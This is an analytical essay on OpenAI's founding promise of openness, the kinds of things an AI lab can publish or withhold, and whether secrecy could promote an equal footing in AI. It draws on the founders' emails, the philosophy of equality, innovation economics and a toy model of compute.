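# OpenAI's mission, secrecy and the debate over an equal footing in AI

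## OpenAI's founding promise and the things a lab can share

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory that wanted to spread the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) widely. Many people took its name as a promise to publish everything. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company to raise capital, and today it sells access to its strongest models rather than giving them away. Critics call that a broken promise. A less familiar argument is that a lab with OpenAI's original aim always had reason to withhold some results, because rich commercial firms gain the most from whatever anyone publishes. Others object that the need for computing power and data limits AI to a few organizations, whatever a lab publishes. Both arguments depend on what OpenAI promised in 2015 and what an AI lab has to share.

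### The announcement of December 2015

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 in a short post (OpenAI, 2015) by Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher who came from Google. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. OpenAI's goal was to develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. A non-profit seemed the right form because it has no shareholders to satisfy.

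The funders had committed $1 billion, although the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. The figure was partly for show, since Musk had told Brockman in November that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook was spending.

The founders said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" their work as papers, blog posts or code, and that the lab would share any patents with the world. This did not require researchers to publish, and the list left out training data and finished models. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015), published in Fortune on launch day, described a stronger commitment, under which any advances would become publicly available. That reading was reasonable, since Altman was saying much the same in interviews.

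The line that bears most directly on equality exists in two versions. On OpenAI's website today, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In *OpenAI Announced*, Conn (2015) posted a copy for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, on the day OpenAI was announced. In that copy, the line ends with "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same ending a day later, so the original almost certainly included "safely". But *Should AI Be Open?*, published on the blog Slate Star Codex on 17 December, has the shorter form, so either OpenAI trimmed the sentence within a week or the blogger quoted loosely.

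Because the promise includes the word "safely", a lab can withhold something dangerous and still keep the promise. The founders had such a limit in mind. In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

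### Many AIs or one

The founders' great fear was that a single company would control advanced AI, and they had in mind Google, which owned the London laboratory DeepMind. Altman had written to Musk in May 2015 that if AI was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should get there first. Three days before the launch, the two men traded drafts of the opening paragraphs. Musk wanted to ensure that the power of digital intelligence was not "overly concentrated", and Altman's version warned against leaving AI "in the hands of the few". The published text expressed the same worry more mildly, replacing both phrases with "broadly and evenly distributed".

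Musk still says he backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, as he told the editor of The Economist in July 2026, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He is not a neutral witness, because he founded a rival company and had lost a lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late (he plans to appeal). But the emails from 2015 support his account on this point.

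Around OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman explained their thinking to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that *Should AI Be Open?* reproduces in part. Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring a few AIs and the other many, and thought that "probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, but said it would be open source and "useable by everyone instead of useable by, say, just Google". He went further than the announcement had, saying that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He added that people who adapted the work would not have to share what they made.

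Levy then asked whether OpenAI would empower a Dr. Evil who used its work. Musk acknowledged that they had debated this quite a bit. Altman replied that humanity copes with the occasional villain because most people are good and together can contain the bad ones. He expected a world with a great many AIs to work the same way, with the many restraining the few. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

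For Altman's argument to hold, most people must mean well, and the AIs in good hands must also roughly match the one in bad hands, which is the harder condition to meet. Brockman spelled out this second condition in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at Wired, where he wrote of "many agents with about the same capabilities" keeping any one bad actor in check. So the founders saw equality as part of how they hoped to stay safe, as well as a matter of fairness. That kind of equality is demanding, because a thousand people with weak AIs do not obviously restrain one company with a strong one, even if they can download whatever they like.

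The Slate Star Codex blogger partly agreed, accepting that if AI improves slowly and its owners can control it, many people will end up with AIs of similar strength, and the right question is who holds them. But if a system could go from the level of a cow to far beyond the human level within a month, the blogger argued, handing out copies would achieve nothing, because the change would happen too fast for anyone to really "have" an AI.

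### What a lab has to give

In 2015 Altman could speak of "anything the group develops" without specifying what that included. Developing an AI model today involves many steps, and a lab can publish or withhold something at nearly every one.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets these weights. Developers feed the network an example, and an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired output, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a text model, the example is a stretch of writing and the desired output is whatever comes next. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights contain what the network has learned.

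The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a leading AI system. They first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a model on all of it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a general "base model". In post-training they refine that model, for instance by training it further on medical images, or by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising the rest. Finally, they build a product around it. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

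Running the finished model to get an answer, which engineers call inference, also requires chips. Newer "reasoning" models need more of them because they work through intermediate steps before they reply. The computing power used for both training and inference is usually called compute. Training takes an enormous amount of it before the model has any users, and inference takes more with every request.

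A lab can therefore share several quite different things, and they are useful to an outsider in different ways.

| What the lab shares | What an outsider can do | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, in papers or posts | Understand a method, test it, improve on it | Working code, the data, the compute for a full-scale run |
| Code | Repeat the procedure, and find details that a paper leaves out | The data and the compute |
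| Training data | Check what went into the model, or train another one on it | The compute, and often the method |
| Weights | Run, study and alter the finished model | The recipe for building it again |
| Hosted access | Put questions to the model and use the answers | The model itself |

Patents, which OpenAI also promised to share, do not fit in the table. A patent already discloses the invention, so sharing one gives outsiders permission to use the invention but very little new knowledge.

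The row on weights causes the most confusion, because people commonly call any model they can download "open source". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the right term for most leading models is "open-weight", since the developers release neither the datasets nor the training pipeline. Yet the profile of Z.AI, a Chinese AI company that helped write the framework, credits the company with an "open-source trillion-parameter model". *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines open-weight more strictly, requiring the developer to supply the complete weights, a full account of the model's architecture, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the pieces a model processes) and enough code to run the model on any input.

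A fully open release, as described in *International AI Safety Report* (2025), includes the full code and training data as well as the weights. With the weights alone, an outsider can use and modify the model. To learn how to make one, or to make a better one, the outsider also needs the code and training data, and then the compute.

Still, the weights alone are useful. A hospital can run the model on its own computers and keep patients' records in the building. A small company can train it further in a language that large developers neglect. Researchers can study its inner workings, which they can't do through a chat window. Tse and colleagues list many such benefits, and Z.AI, which develops models of this kind, has a clear interest in emphasizing them. They are just as direct about the drawbacks. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot see what anyone does with the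 model. The release is also irreversible, whereas a lab that keeps a model closed can still open it later. They add that running and adapting the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, even though the download is free.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the company's machines, and people use the model through a website or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. The public uses ChatGPT this way. Users can probe the model's behaviour and find its faults, but they cannot know whether one model or several produced an answer, or what processing happened before and after. The company decides who has access, and it can monitor use, change the model or withdraw it. A lab may also keep a model entirely for its own staff, in which case outsiders may not know that it exists.

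A customer of a hosted model can still collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from the most advanced ones.

Secrecy here means withholding methods, data, code or weights. A lab can withhold all four and still be widely useful, with hundreds of millions of people using its product every day.

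### The puzzle

Publishing seems the natural way to make AI "broadly and evenly distributed", and Altman spoke to Levy as though it were. Copying a paper or a file of weights costs almost nothing. Only the lab has what it withholds, but a university group can get whatever it publishes on the same terms as Google.

But Google can read the papers too, and unlike the university group, it has the chips to try a new method at full scale, the data to train on, the engineers to make it work and the customers to sell it to. If a published result is more useful to those who already have these things, then giving it to everyone may most help the company that OpenAI's founders set out to offset. A lab that cared about even distribution would then have a reason for secrecy unrelated to danger or profit.

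OpenAI does not seem to have defended secrecy for the sake of equality in its early years. On an early mission page, it promised that it would "not keep information private for private benefit" and expected to create formal processes, in the long term, for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. It did not mention equality there as a reason for secrecy, so anyone who wants to defend secrecy on that ground has to argue from the founders' stated aim and their fear of Google.

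## What an equal footing in AI could mean

Anyone who defends secrecy for the sake of equality has to say which equality they mean, because "equal footing" doesn't specify who is being compared or in what respect. Sutskever specified both narrowly in July 2017, when he wrote about being on "almost equal footing with Google on compute". OpenAI could reach that goal while the two companies left everyone else behind. Equal access would not guarantee equal control either, since everyone on Earth could have the same chatbot while one company decided what it would answer.

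### Between whom

An equal footing might mean equality between OpenAI and Google, or among all companies, all people or all countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality raises the general question of whether a gap between two groups is bad because of the groups themselves or because of how their individual members fare. A gap between companies seems to matter only for its effects on people. It could leave customers with a single supplier, or give a few executives power that nobody can check, which is what worried OpenAI's founders. A more equal contest between companies can still fail to prevent these harms, for instance if two giants match each other and split the market.

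Most theories of equality cover only people within one society, and philosophers disagree about whether rich countries owe equality to poor ones. OpenAI has promised to benefit "humanity as a whole", so it can hardly limit equality to one society.

An equal footing in AI could mean equality in at least six things: methods, model weights, the capacity to train models, the use of models, income from them, and a say in decisions about them. A party can gain in one and fall behind in another.

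### Four things people call democratisation

People in AI usually speak of "democratising" AI rather than of an equal footing. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language technology and machine learning that invoke the idea, and found that 59% do not explain how democratisation would happen and 75% do not state its purpose.

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) looked at how AI companies use the word "democratising" and found four aims. Democratising *use* means making AI easy for many people to use, through lower prices, simpler interfaces and, in some countries, better internet connections. Democratising *development* means helping more people to build it. A company can do that by releasing models, paying for chips, or training and organising people. With money from the French government, the start-up Hugging Face coordinated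 more than 1,000 volunteers over a year to build BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.

Democratising *profits* means spreading the money AI companies make, through taxes, gifts or binding promises. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Democratising *governance* means giving more people a say over what companies build, who may use it and who gets the money.

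These aims can collide. A public that had a say might vote to keep some models locked up, which would set back both use and development. Seger and colleagues think the public's say should win, because wide access is worth having only if it suits the people who will live with the results. They would rather that speakers who just mean "broad accessibility" said so. (One of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind, which has some interest in the idea that openness and democracy are different things. The argument holds up anyway.)

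An AI lab can act without a public mandate whether it releases its work or keeps it secret. Stability AI decided on its own to let anyone download its image generator. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company, defended the release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world", but nobody had elected Stability AI either. The same is true of a lab that decides on its own to withhold a result, whether for the sake of equality or for another reason.

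The philosopher Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the demand that more people take part directly in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that no real need for legitimacy requires such participation, that it overlaps with institutions that already govern, and that it takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own. Himmelreich also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies and executives that already carry out collective decisions more democratic.

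Some of these objections are hard to dismiss. Seger and colleagues concede that participants in open consultations are usually self-selected, so the results have a weak claim to represent the public. One remedy they describe is to choose participants by lot, as for a jury. The complaint about overlap is less convincing, at least internationally, because a country's regulators have limited power over a model used worldwide. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, although they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Himmelreich's objections concern governance, so someone who doubts that citizens' panels should steer OpenAI can still want its profits spread widely.

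### Five cases

| What someone provides | Who becomes more equal, and in what | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | Research groups, in knowledge of a method | The chips, data and staff to use it; income; say over decisions |
| Downloadable weights that need a server full of chips | Organisations that own or can rent such a server, in running and altering the model | The capacity to train the next model; the position of anyone without a server |
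| A free chatbot | People with an internet connection and a language the model handles, in everyday use | Control of the model; knowledge of how it works; profits |
| A grant of chips to universities | Universities and companies, in the capacity to train and run models | Use by the general public; profits; probably most of the gap in chips |
| A cash dividend from AI profits | Everyone who receives it, in income | Methods, weights and the capacity to train; power over the company |

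The paper and the weights are available to everyone on the same terms, but *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) points out that equal access does nothing about existing gaps in knowledge, capabilities and staff.

The free chatbot requires the least of its users, but it doesn't reach everybody. Northeastern University's *The False Promise of AI Democratization* reports that about 68% of the world's population has internet access, and contrasts ChatGPT's claimed support for about 50 languages with the roughly 7,000 in use. Many of the 7,000 have very few speakers, so the comparison exaggerates how many people are left out. Companies also tend to charge for their more powerful tools. Using a model doesn't give people control of it, either. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) likens large AI systems to nuclear power, which only a powerful central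 operator can run and everyone else in effect leases.

The grant of chips goes only to those who are behind. Google gets nothing from it, unless it sells them the chips.

One proposal for the dividend is the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away a meaningful part of its profits in any year when they exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. World output is above $100 trillion, so the company would have to make more than $1 trillion in profit in a year, which no company has ever done. The money would go to a body that funds charities, infrastructure or governments, and households might never receive any cash.

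Even a generous dividend would not satisfy relational egalitarians. These philosophers care less about equal shares than about whether people relate to each other as equals, and many object above all to unchecked power (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Egalitarianism*, 2025). A monthly payment from an AI company makes people richer, but they remain just as dependent on the company if they have no say over it. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) argues for a right of this relational kind, to influence AI systems and not only have access to them.

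### Ratios and gaps

Suppose that a large company has 1,000 units of some AI capability and a university group has 10, and that a published method raises each by 20%, to 1,200 and 12. The company still has 100 times as much as the group, but the difference between them has grown from 990 units to 1,188. Whether publication made them less equal depends on whether one measures the ratio or the difference.

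In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin compares a population in which some people are at level 2,000 and the rest at 1,000 with another in which the levels are 20 and 10. Many would prefer the richer population all things considered, but Temkin finds it hard to deny that its inequality is worse, with a gap of 1,000 instead of 10. Temkin also separates egalitarians from people who only want to give priority to the worse off, though these people often call themselves egalitarians too. Those who only want to give such priority should welcome the published method, because the university group gained 2 units and the company's gain of 200 did not in itself harm that group.

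For AI, the right measure depends on what the capability is for. A hospital that wants a model to read scans needs one that is good enough, and has little reason to care how far ahead Google is. Companies competing for the same customers care a great deal about who is ahead. OpenAI's founders did too, because they hoped that many AIs would restrain a bad one, which required the others to be about as strong as the bad one.

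The assumption that both would improve by 20% was also convenient. If the university group lacked the chips to try the method at full scale and improved by only 5%, it would fall further behind, whether measured by the ratio or the gap. If the company had already discovered the method, publication would help only the university group, and both the ratio and the gap would shrink.

### Holding back those ahead

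A gap narrows when those behind get help, such as a grant of chips, or when those ahead are held back. A lab that withholds a result holds back everyone, because it can't publish the result to others while keeping it from Google.

It can try to share selectively, but Seger and colleagues give two examples of this failing. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others case by case, and within about a week someone had leaked them to the public. Google's researchers published a paper on a technique for cloning styles in AI-generated art but withheld the code. Eleven days later one person had reproduced it for Stability AI's image generator, and then released that version. Both companies were worried about misuse, not about rich rivals, but rivals also get access to anything that leaks to the public.

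The levelling-down objection is a standard complaint in philosophy about holding people back for the sake of equality. If half of a population were incurably blind, blinding the other half would make everyone equal. If equality is valuable in itself, this would be an improvement in at least one respect, and most people find that conclusion monstrous because nobody gains. Philosophers who raise the objection conclude that equality is worth having only when it benefits someone.

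Temkin argues that the levelling-down objection gets its force from the principle that one situation can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for somebody. He rejects that principle. If the wicked fare better than the good, for example, many people would think it more just for the wicked to fare less well, even if nobody gained. So Temkin accepts that levelling down makes things better in one respect, though it may still be wrong overall.

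Withholding a method seems open to the same objection, and in one way it is worse than the blindness case, because those behind lose too. In the university group example, secrecy leaves the company at 1,000 instead of 1,200 and the group at 10 instead of 12. The gap is smaller than it would have been, but nobody is better off. The lab could reply that it takes nothing from anyone and only declines to share its method, which may excuse the lab but doesn't improve the outcome.

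A more promising reply is that 12 units may be worth less than 10 once the company has 1,200. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift call a good positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in the distribution. A degree is positional in the job market because it is worth less when other applicants have better ones. According to Brighouse's summary of their argument in *More on Positional Goods* (2004), levelling down such goods can leave some people better off in absolute terms and can make competition fairer. If the company's extra 200 units would let it take over a small lab's market, the small lab gains from secrecy and the levelling-down objection no longer applies.

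But Brighouse and Swift also note that some goods have both positional and non-positional value. A small lab might lose its customers to a better method for reading scans, while patients would benefit whoever sold it to the hospital. Withholding the method avoids the objection only if one considers just the companies, and equality between companies was only a means to an end. Anyone defending secrecy for the public's sake has to show that people would lose more from Google's longer lead than they would gain from the method. That could be true if Google were close to controlling AI by itself, but a belief in equality is not enough to show it.

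Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, rejects Brighouse and Swift's claim about levelling down and prefers the economist Fred Hirsch's original concept of positional goods as scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as Old Masters and leadership jobs. By that definition, a published method is about as far from positional as a good can be, because anyone can copy it. The things AI companies compete for, such as the best researchers and, in the short run, the most advanced chips, come closer. If three jobs go to the three highest-ranked applicants, holding back the top applicant may change who gets a job but not how many jobs there are.

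Another approach is to make position matter less, which *Positional Goods and Social Equality* treats as an alternative to levelling down. The Windfall Clause would do this to some extent, since coming second is less of a disadvantage if the winner has to share.

### From access to benefits

In 2020 a former employee of another AI safety organisation wrote in an online discussion that OpenAI seemed to have moved from seeking widespread access to AI towards seeking widespread benefits, and thought this an improvement. Sutskever had privately drawn the same distinction in January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch. In an email that *AI Narrative Breakdown* quotes, he took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone "should benefit from the fruits of AI", and thought it fine not to share the science.

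Secrecy conflicts with every kind of access except hosted access, since the others depend on the very things that a secretive lab withholds.

AI can benefit people who never use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug-discovery system that few people would have much use for and that someone could repurpose to find new poisons. A small number of approved researchers could run it in a controlled setting while everyone who needed the medicines got them. The profits could be spread in the same way. So a lab can keep its methods secret without contradicting the aim of an equal footing in health or income. But secrecy can't give everyone an equal chance to build AI, although it might help the lab keep level with a richer rival.

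People waiting for benefits such as medicines or payments depend on the company that promised them, which can change its mind unless a contract or a law backs the promise. People who have already downloaded a model's weights would still have them if it did.

In 2023 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to share access to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a say in its governance widely and fairly, as well as its benefits. OpenAI uses the term AGI for AI that is generally smarter than humans. The public could have a say over a lab that published nothing only if someone acting for the public could see what the lab was withholding.

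## The argument that publishing helps the richest firms most

A lab that wants to see AI spread evenly, and that expects Google to gain the most from its papers, could reason as follows:

1. The lab wants AI to be less concentrated than it would be without the lab.
2. Whatever the lab publishes reaches the dominant firms along with everyone else.
3. Dominant firms turn a published method into more extra capability than others can.
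4. Nothing obliges them to share what they build with it.
5. A lab that holds to its mission and withholds its methods can catch up with the dominant firms, and can then spread the gains.

So the lab should withhold its methods.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have put all five premises together, though several people there held some of them. Premise 2 is the easiest to accept. In a July 2017 progress update, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures a kind of parkour, and had acknowledged this in its papers. He apparently considered this a success, since he listed it alongside a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube in simulation. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

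Without premise 5, the argument shows at most that publishing does nothing to reduce concentration. If a lab keeps its methods secret but never catches up, Google stays in front and everyone else goes without the methods. The lab can catch up only if its secrets last long enough, and even then, any benefit to others depends on what it does with its lead. The conclusion also requires that the reduction in concentration outweigh what other people lose when they can't use the methods.

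### Who has come close to saying it

An email from Andrej Karpathy to Musk on 31 January 2018 comes closest to stating this argument outright. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI work at Tesla. Earlier that day he had sent Musk a chart of the number of papers that various institutions had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top American universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and asked Karpathy what made sense.

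Karpathy answered that computing power, data and infrastructure drove most progress in AI. He said anyone could re-implement a published algorithm almost immediately, but algorithms were "inert without the scale to also make them scary". If OpenAI could not seriously compete and kept doing its research in the open, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could easily copy its advances and use them at scale.

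That covers premises 2 and 3, but Karpathy recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for research on Google's scale, rather than become secretive. Musk forwarded the email the next morning with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right", as OpenAI (2024) confirmed in a post about its dispute with him. Both men worked for Tesla, which would have absorbed OpenAI, so they had an interest in the advice they gave. The reasoning doesn't depend on Tesla, though. If a method is worth little without scale, a lab can either hide the method or get the scale, and Karpathy thought OpenAI lacked the scale.

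Sutskever had used similar reasoning two years earlier, in the email telling Musk that OpenAI need not share its science. He worried that open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. In his reasoning too, a published method is most useful to whoever has the hardware, but he was worried about safety rather than inequality.

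OpenAI gave a reason closer to the argument in 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves while failing to open-source their technology. According to KTVU's live court report, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, OpenAI's side said that it had publicly dropped the "open source" part of its stated mission in 2022, and that it kept its technology closed to avoid accelerating competitors' progress. Any company could give that reason for secrecy, which promotes an equal footing only if the competitors are richer. OpenAI by then had the backing of Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in it between 2019 and 2023.

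### Inventors and the owners of everything else

Economists have studied the mechanism behind premise 3 for decades, mostly outside AI. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece asked why firms often earn so little from their innovations while customers, imitators and others benefit.

Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, tells the story of EMI, a British company that made records and electronics. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed far more training and servicing for the scanner than they were used to, and EMI could not provide it. General Electric and Technicare, which already sold medical equipment, could. They copied the scanner's essential features, and by 1978 EMI had lost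 its lead. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in October 1979. That same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to a rescuer.

EMI lacked what Teece calls complementary assets, meaning whatever a firm needs besides the idea to profit from it. Some are generic, like a factory that can make any running shoe, and an inventor can buy or rent them. Others are specialised and hard to get quickly. If rivals can easily copy the idea and a few firms control the specialised assets, those firms are likely to take most of the profit. Teece thinks they could conceivably take all of it if their control were complete.

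AI research fits this description fairly well. One of Teece's examples of knowledge that is almost impossible to protect is an algorithm, the simplex method for solving certain optimisation problems. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) applied the theory to deep learning, machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Since much of the software is open source, a company that wants to profit from it needs large amounts of good data and a distinct product. Chips are harder to classify, because ten are a generic asset that anyone can rent, but a hundred thousand working together are not.

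There are two reasons to be careful with the analogy. First, Teece explains who gets the profits, while premise 3 is about who gets the capability. EMI lost its business, but hospitals still got scanners, from firms that were better at maintaining the machines. Second, publishing a method helps the biggest firms most only if they own the scarce complementary assets, and they may not. When Dow Chemical began to make rigid polyurethane foam in the 1960s, many small firms quickly imitated it and did well because their costs were lower.

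*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, argues that a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially depends on what the firm already knows, much of which is a by-product of its own research. Firms therefore don't benefit equally from a published paper. A company with hundreds of AI researchers can see what matters in it and put it to use within days, while a company with two programmers may not notice it.

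Absorptive capacity, however, depends on expertise as well as money, and publication can leave behind organizations that lack either. A good university group may understand a new paper as well as Google does but lack the computing power to run the method at full scale. A small business may be able to rent the chips but have no one who knows how to use them.

### A toy model with three players

Simple arithmetic shows when publishing favours the giant. Suppose that an organisation's capability equals the quality of its methods multiplied by the square root of its number of chips. The square root stands for diminishing returns, so that 100 times as many chips give 10 times the capability. A giant has 100,000 chips, a lab has 600 and a small group has 10. (The first two figures are Sutskever's, for Google's research group Google Brain and for OpenAI in July 2017, from an email that OpenAI published.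 The ten chips are invented.)

All three start with methods of quality 1, so their capabilities are about 316, 24.5 and 3.2. The lab then discovers a method that doubles quality.

| Case | Giant's lead over the lab | Lab's lead over the small group | Giant's lead over the small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 12.9 times | 7.7 times | 100 times |
| Published, everyone doubles | 12.9 | 7.7 | 100 |
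| Withheld, only the lab doubles | 6.5 | 15.5 | 100 |
| Published, but the small group improves only by half | 12.9 | 10.3 | 133 |
| Published, but the method works only above 1,000 chips | 25.8 | 7.7 | 200 |
| Withheld, and the method works only above 1,000 chips | 12.9 | 7.7 | 100 |

If everyone can use the method equally well, publishing it doesn't change the ratios between the players. Premise 3 then fails, at least for someone who measures inequality by ratios, though the difference between the giant and the lab still grows from about 292 units to 583. Publication widens the ratios only if the method works better at large scale or the weaker players absorb less of it. In this example, unequal absorption hurts only the small group, because the lab invented the method and fully understands it.

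Withholding the ordinary method roughly halves the giant's lead over the lab, but the small group stays 100 times behind the giant and ends up twice as far behind the lab as before. Secrecy therefore brings the two strongest players closer together and leaves the small group far behind both. That might satisfy a founder who feared that Google would be alone at the top. It is harder to reconcile with Brockman's hope for "many agents with about the same capabilities", because it narrows only the gap between the top two.

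The case against publishing is strongest for the method with a threshold, because publishing it doubles the giant's lead over both of the others. Secrecy is also least satisfying for this method, because the lab has only 600 chips and needs more than 1,000 to benefit. If it withholds the method now, nobody can use it. With 5,000 chips, the number Sutskever wanted, the lab would be about 4.5 times behind the giant if it published and 2.2 times behind if it did not. But the extra chips would help the lab more than the secret would. Going from 600 to 5,000 chips without any new method cuts the giant's lead from 12.9 times to 4.5.

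### Do new methods favour large budgets?

The toy model's two kinds of method have a published counterpart. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, wanted to know whether AI systems that improve AI research would speed up progress. They write *A* for the efficiency of the algorithms and *T* for the compute used in training, and compare two formulas for capability *C*:

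*C = A × T*  
*C = min(A, T) × T*

In the first formula, a better algorithm raises everyone's capability by the same proportion. In the second, which they offer as an extreme case, a developer gains from a better algorithm only while *T* is larger than *A*. If a giant has *T* = 100, a lab has *T* = 6, and *A* rises from 5 to 10, both double their capability under the first formula. Under the second, the giant still doubles, from 500 to 1,000, but the lab rises only from 30 to 36, so the giant goes from about 17 times the lab's capability to about 28 times.

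Some experiments suggest that a good deal of real progress has been of the second kind, where the advantage grows with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models at a range of sizes using two designs, the LSTM, which was common before 2017, and the Transformer, which is behind today's chatbots. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

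The team then extrapolated to the compute budget that the trend among notable models gives for 2023. They estimated that, at that scale, all the innovations they considered had together made training about 3,360 times more efficient than with LSTMs. At small scales the total gain was less than 100 times. The move to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data made up 88% of the large-scale gain (measured in logarithms, so that successive multiplications add up). Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms have helped developers with large budgets much more than those with small budgets.

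This is real support for premise 3, but it has some large gaps. The biggest model they trained had 29 million parameters (roughly, weights), which is tiny by current standards, and small errors in the trend would change the 2023 estimate substantially. They ran no experiments on training data and did not cover the newer methods for training models to reason. Most of the individual improvements they tested helped equally at every scale, usually by less than a factor of two. A lab that published only improvements like these would barely change the ratios. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from models' test scores, assumes in its main calculation that gains do not depend on scale, and leaves it to future work to measure how much they do.

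New methods need not help large training runs most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to huge runs because they expected to have ever more compute. Under a lasting shortage, they might have looked for methods that make the most of small runs, as academic labs do to some extent. A lab that wants to promote equality could therefore publish methods that help small budgets and withhold those that help only large ones, but it may not be able to tell them apart. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with great advantages at scale can look modest in a small test. A lab with 600 chips might publish a method it considers minor, then learn from Google's next paper that it greatly improves large runs.

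People with small budgets can gain a lot in absolute terms, whatever happens to the ratios. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that classifies photographs. Better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. More people can then reach a given level of accuracy, which they call the access effect, and each budget buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. If everyone can use the improvements equally, capabilities spread while the biggest spenders stay ahead.

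Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a very large firm can gain almost nothing from a better method, and others can catch up. In financial trading, by contrast, a firm with a slightly better model may take most of the profits. Premise 3 therefore matters most in direct competition like this.

### What Google gave back

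Google had no obligation to share in return, as premise 4 states, but it shared a great deal. Its researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In 2020, OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Google's DeepMind found flaws in that rule and published a better one in 2022. The Transformer and DeepMind's rule account for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, and both came from the company that OpenAI was supposed to offset.

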